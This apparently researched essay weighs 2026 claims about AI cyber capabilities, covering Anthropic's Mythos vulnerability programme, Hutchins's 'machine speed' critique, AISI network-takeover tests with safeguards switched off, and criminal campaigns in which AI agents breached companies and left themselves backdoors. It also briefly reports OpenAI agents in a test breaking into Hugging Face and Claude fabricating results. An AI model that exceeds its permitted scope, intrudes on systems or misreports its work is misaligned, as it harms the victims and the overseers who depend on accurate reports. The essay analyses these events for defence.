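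Hutchins also argued that criminals have little use for exploits, because they "can get you to give them your password." He guessed that about 99% of the attacks in Expel's logs involved phishing or stolen identities. Greg Notch, Expel's chief technology officer, agreed about current attackers but expected cheap exploits to attract new attackers who couldn't afford them before. Hutchins agreed that this applied to poorer states. The logs can't settle the disagreement about criminals, since they only show what attackers choose while good exploits are expensive.

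### Did the flaws turn out to matter?

In April, Beaumont proposed judging Mythos by whether any of the flaws it had found in open-source software proved important. He expected important flaws to prompt warnings from CISA and other national agencies, but saw almost none. The trade publication CSO reported that month that the security company VulnCheck had found only one entry attributable to Glasswing in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

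It was too early to judge in April because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. Anthropic allowed up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details, so the details of even those reported on launch day could stay secret until late August. Later, the security company AhnLab issued its *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, covering widely used software such as the web server NGINX and the encryption library wolfSSL. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reported that some of Claude's findings had led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

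*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated two abilities that the April argument had mixed together. The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty range was three to 13 months, so even the low estimate put Mythos ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model, which would fit Hutchins's argument about money. In curl, a data transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.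 Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities weren't just hype, and that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws.

By November the sceptics had better numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings but had listed only 7,349 in its public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave VulnCheck's breakdown of that list:

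| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| **Total listed** | **7,349** |

About 4% of the valid flaws that Anthropic had reported were marked fixed. This is a poor result for a project meant to secure software before attackers get similar models, but the figure measures how many flaws get fixed more than how well they are found. Anthropic admitted in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write the fixes. The shortage of money and motivation that Hutchins described remains, but it now slows checking and fixing more than finding flaws.

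The ledger also leaves out much of the programme. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that it never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. According to Expel's *Cybersecurity blog*, Microsoft's October release was its largest ever, with 1,414 CVEs, two of which attackers were already exploiting. The total doesn't show how many of these flaws AI had found.

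VulnCheck argued that the danger had been overstated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic (0.45%). But a successful repair programme would also keep exploitation low, so the figure can't show how useful the flaws would have been to attackers who found them first.

By Beaumont's test, AI has found flaws in important software, and more of them than a reader of his April posts would have expected. He was right that few of Anthropic's own findings have caused any visible emergency.

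### Motive and exaggeration

Hutchins distrusted the Mythos announcement partly because it is easy, he said in Garrison's transcript, to call a new product superintelligent and add that "you can't see it because it's just too good". Beaumont's jibe about "VC money" suggests a company trying to impress its investors. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* says more generally that AI companies sometimes advertise the power of their products by publicising the harm they can do. Security vendors have a similar incentive to publicise danger, but an AI company can also control who gets to test the product.

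None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated, but there are a few real gaps between what it claimed and what happened. The phrase "largely executed without human intervention" fits badly with Klein's description of people building the framework and reviewing each stage. Mythos's launch report claimed thousands of serious flaws by extrapolating from 198 manually reviewed reports. Anthropic's ledger gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, while curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had assessed or published by November. Those figures may cover different kinds of reports, since Anthropic had begun to leave some of the checking to maintainers, but the company hasn't explained the difference.

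In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out a more basic gap in Anthropic's evidence. They called the April examples a "highlight reel" because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. A model that finds every real flaw is much less useful if experts must sort through thousands of false ones. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) still objected to the company's "trust us" approach.

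But Anthropic also published facts that it would have left out if its only aim were marketing, including Claude's fabricated results, the missing sandbox and the failed remote attacks on Linux. It released cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished findings, so outsiders can later confirm that the documents existed in April. Schneier and Lie saw the decision to hold Mythos back as evidence of seriousness. Outside testing has since weakened Hutchins's complaint that nobody could see the product. Epoch AI's comparison supports the claim about exploits, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also calls the model a step up.

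## Hutchins on "machine speed", and the attacks recorded in 2026

The dispute over Mythos was mostly about finding flaws. Hutchins's MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, from September 2026, is about what attackers do once they are inside a network. Security vendors were telling customers that AI had let attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI could stop them. Hutchins thinks both claims are false, but his case against the second is much stronger.

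### Worms, rented tools and the manual part of an attack

Fast automated attacks are far older than language models. In 1988 the Morris Worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins wrote that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

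But a worm only repeats the methods its author gave it, and the vendors are worried about attacks that need decisions. Hutchins accepts this distinction. Ransomware attackers often use automation to gain initial access to a company, but then do most of the work by hand. Vendors who talk about machine speed usually mean that AI will take over this manual work.

He gives two reasons why it mostly hasn't. Criminals can rent nearly everything they need, including malware, phishing and access to company networks, and he thinks these are cheaper and better than anything they could build with AI. He also thinks the route from a first foothold to control of a network varies so little that a simple script could follow it. Attackers haven't written the script because they already succeed often enough by hand.

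The second reason is less reassuring than he makes it sound. If criminals stick with manual work only because automation takes time and money to build, a free tool that automates the work could get them to switch quickly. Criminals were using several such tools by the autumn.

### Why a faster alert doesn't help much

Hutchins's argument about defence starts from breakout time, the time an attacker takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes. Vendors of an "AI SOC", a security operations centre in which AI agents replace most of the analysts, promise to read alerts faster than people can. But after an alert is read, somebody still has to declare an incident, agree on a response, isolate the machine and lock the stolen accounts, and in many companies this involves other departments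 and takes days.

If containment takes 30 minutes, an AI that understands the alert instantly would still finish one minute after the average attacker. Human analysts who need 20 minutes to read the alert would finish 21 minutes after the attacker. Cutting containment to one minute would help more than adding the AI, because the same analysts would then finish eight minutes before the attacker.

Hutchins miscalculated how long a language model would need to assess a text as long as his essay. He estimated between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes, based on speeds of 30 to 400 tokens per second. Those are typical speeds for writing, and models read much faster than they write. The mistake doesn't affect his main point, which holds even if the AI takes no time at all.

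His remedies are ordinary and mostly come with products that companies already own. Windows can keep login secrets in a protected area that an intruder on the machine can't read (Credential Guard), and can give every computer a different local administrator password (LAPS). Firewalls can block unnecessary connections between office computers. Administrators should keep their most powerful accounts off ordinary machines. Some alerts, such as those for the theft of stored passwords, are almost never false. For these, the security software should cut off the machine and lock the account before anyone investigates, because a company can reconnect a computer later but "can't un-ransom a network".

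Hutchins agrees with the vendors that people are too slow to stop a fast attacker. He also wants automation, but with fixed rules instead of the language model they want. That seems right for clear-cut alerts. Ambiguous ones still need judgement, and he grants that AI should help human analysts get through them faster.

He also argues that defending with AI is harder than attacking with it, because an attacker's agent can usually detect whether a step worked, while a defender's agent must also account for false alarms, the law and keeping the business running. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. But Chismon took this as a reason to expect more AI-enabled attacks,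 which Hutchins was much less willing to predict.

### CrowdStrike's numbers

Hutchins took the 29-minute average breakout time from a CrowdStrike report that also gave a fastest breakout of 27 seconds and an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries. He called the breakout times solid and gave the 89% little weight. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a flyingpenguin blog post that endorses his advice on defence, argues that he keeps the numbers that help him, just as vendors do, even though all three figures come from the same company's monitoring and have the same selection bias.

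The objection is partly right, because CrowdStrike sees only its own customers' intrusions. The average for everyone else may not be 29 minutes, and "solid" is too strong. But breakout time is the gap between two recorded events, while a count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries depends on someone deciding which groups deserve that label. The MIT Sloan paper is an example of how badly that can be done. A percentage rise also means little without the starting number. Flyingpenguin leaves out that Hutchins then accepted CrowdStrike's AI claim for the sake of argument and showed that his advice would be the same.

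Hutchins's claim that breakout times have fallen "at a steady rate" since before ChatGPT is less well supported. They were falling, but CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) described a dramatic fall over the previous two years, to an average of about 90 minutes for criminal groups. This also answers flyingpenguin's complaint that Hutchins dates public access to generative AI about a year too late, since much of the fall came before even the earlier dates flyingpenguin proposes.

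The rate has not been steady, however. Slashdot's *CrowdStrike Says Attackers Are Moving Through Networks in Under 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that attackers were 65% faster on average in 2025 than in 2024, which puts the 2024 average at about 48 minutes. The average time therefore fell by about 19% a year from 2021 to 2024, and by 40% in 2025. One year's change in one company's data can't show that AI was the cause. But attackers using AI to move faster would produce the same pattern, so the graph is weaker evidence for Hutchins than he suggests.

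### What an AI attack on a network costs

Hutchins found no reliable comparison of AI and human breakout times, so he turned to AISI's test of Mythos. Taking over the test network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders, so Hutchins saw the seven failures as a reason to doubt that attackers could speed up their intrusions just by using a language model.

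He then estimated the cost of each success. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which he priced at $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output. With three successes in ten, each success takes 3.33 attempts on average and so costs between $8,333 and $41,667, which he rounded to $8,000–$42,000. He wrote that a criminal could hire several people for that money. The arithmetic is correct, but the upper end is unrealistic because an agent usually reads far more than it writes. The estimate also assumes that every attempt used its full token budget.

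His figures were out of date when he published them. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported a newer result for Mythos, six successes in ten on the same network, which lowers his estimate to about $4,200–$20,800. flyingpenguin pointed out that Mythos was the wrong model to price, because Anthropic had limited it to about forty approved organisations and criminals couldn't buy it. Cheaper models that anyone can download were a better guide. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's finding that these were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, at a fraction of the cost.

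In December AISI published a result that makes the cost argument obsolete. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both OpenAI models took over a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

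| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete takeovers | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Security controls | Weak | Stronger, with automated controls |
| People defending it | None | None |
| Cost per success | $8,000–$42,000 (Hutchins's estimate) | $168 (median) |

The new price is between 1/50 and 1/250 of Hutchins's. AISI allowed a person 20 hours for the easier network. Over that time, $168 comes to about $8 an hour, which is too little for any criminal to hire a skilled intruder.

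The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The extra access matters less for Hutchins's argument, which is about what happens after an attacker has a foothold, than for the question of whether AI can break in from outside.

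In the April interview he also doubted that language models could reason well enough to run an attack without a human operator. That view is now out of date too. According to Thesis9, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its networks before. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that the success rate on a test of complete attacks, which requires planning and recovery from failed steps, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

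The models are still not fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes. That time covers a whole takeover, so it isn't comparable with a 29-minute breakout, but it doesn't support the vendors' description of attacks as too fast for any person to follow.

### Are AI attacks "extremely rare"?

Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare", and that every attack involving AI makes headlines. The only example he named was PromptLock, the university project. He relied on more than a decade of studying criminals' servers. That is real expertise, but outsiders can't check it, just as they can't check CrowdStrike's monitoring.

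Two cases were already public. flyingpenguin cites session logs that OALABS published in June. The logs show how an amateur in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least fourteen companies. The agents worked out most of the steps from brief instructions, so this was close to an AI-run attack. The case is also hard to reconcile with the results Hutchins got when he posed as a novice, because this amateur left the work to agents.

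The other case, which became public a week before the essay, involves the ransomware group Aurora. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* summarises six weeks of logs that the security company Gambit found on exposed servers. In April and May, an operator directed the AI agent in Cursor, SpaceX's coding tool, inside ten organisations. The agent scanned networks and tried to gain further access, but sometimes failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. In one attack that the security company Vali Cyber describes, the operator then started the encryption by hand.

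Aurora's attacks were therefore AI-assisted, and they were the kind Hutchins had in mind, because the agent did the manual work between the first foothold and the ransom. Separating servers from ordinary machines and restricting administrators' accounts would probably have hindered the agent, just as it would have hindered a person doing the same work.

The clearest AI-run case began on 25 September, three weeks after the essay. A Chinese-speaking hacker used Cairn, a free AI hacking platform, against more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and broke into those of over 100 companies. Citing the security company NorForge, Colliander (2026) reported in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* that AI agents did almost all the work. The victims included the tractor maker John Deere. Cross's *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (2026) said that intrusions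 took under 23 hours on average and that the agents left themselves a way back in, apparently to steal payment card details later. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken data, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026).

Breaking into a website is much easier than taking over a company's network, so the $50 is not a fair comparison with Hutchins's thousands. But the campaign undermines his use of failure rates. He thought Mythos's 70% failure rate should have made people less excited. Cairn's agents failed at more than 90% of their targets, but Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) put the cost of each attempt at about $5, so an attacker could afford that many failures.

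*AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three threat actors used Cairn. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers three more campaigns, some autonomous and some AI-assisted. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI ran that attack, with no criminal behind it.

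These are still a very small share of all attacks. Hutchins estimates that a single empty server on the internet may receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. But his claim that every AI attack makes headlines can't be right, because someone first has to discover that AI was involved. Gambit found Aurora's logs because somebody had left them exposed, and NorForge could watch the Cairn campaign while it was happening. A break-in by more careful attackers would look ordinary to investigators. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody has a good estimate of the total.

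Official assessments changed within weeks of the essay. In late September, Martin reported that no rise in attacks had followed the year's surge in software fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) then reported that the NCSC had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency gave no count in its 24 November announcement, but it said organisations in multiple sectors had reported incidents, and it named six AI hacking frameworks, including Cairn. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission. Describing AI-run attacks as "extremely rare" was defensible in early September, when Hutchins also wrote that most criminals were not adopting generative AI "at least not yet", but it was no longer safe by the end of November.

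### Whether the basics are enough

The same NCSC announcement supports his advice. Martin quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses these frameworks exploit are "new or novel", and that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its assessment includes Cairn, so ordinary defences would probably have stopped most of the October intrusions. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. It said they work faster than people, but gave equal emphasis to their low cost and their persistence in checking everything.

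Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with Hutchins's argument. He wrote that good preventive defences can cut off "pretty much every path" an attacker would take. AISI built the network with the NCSC's advice, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design, yet GPT-6.2 Astra got through every time. Nobody was there to respond, so the test doesn't show that a well-run company would have failed to stop the attack. But it suggests that hardening alone won't stop the strongest models, and that detection and automatic quarantine matter more than his essay implies.

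The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Both are the kind of basic measure Hutchins recommends, but few organisations patch that quickly.
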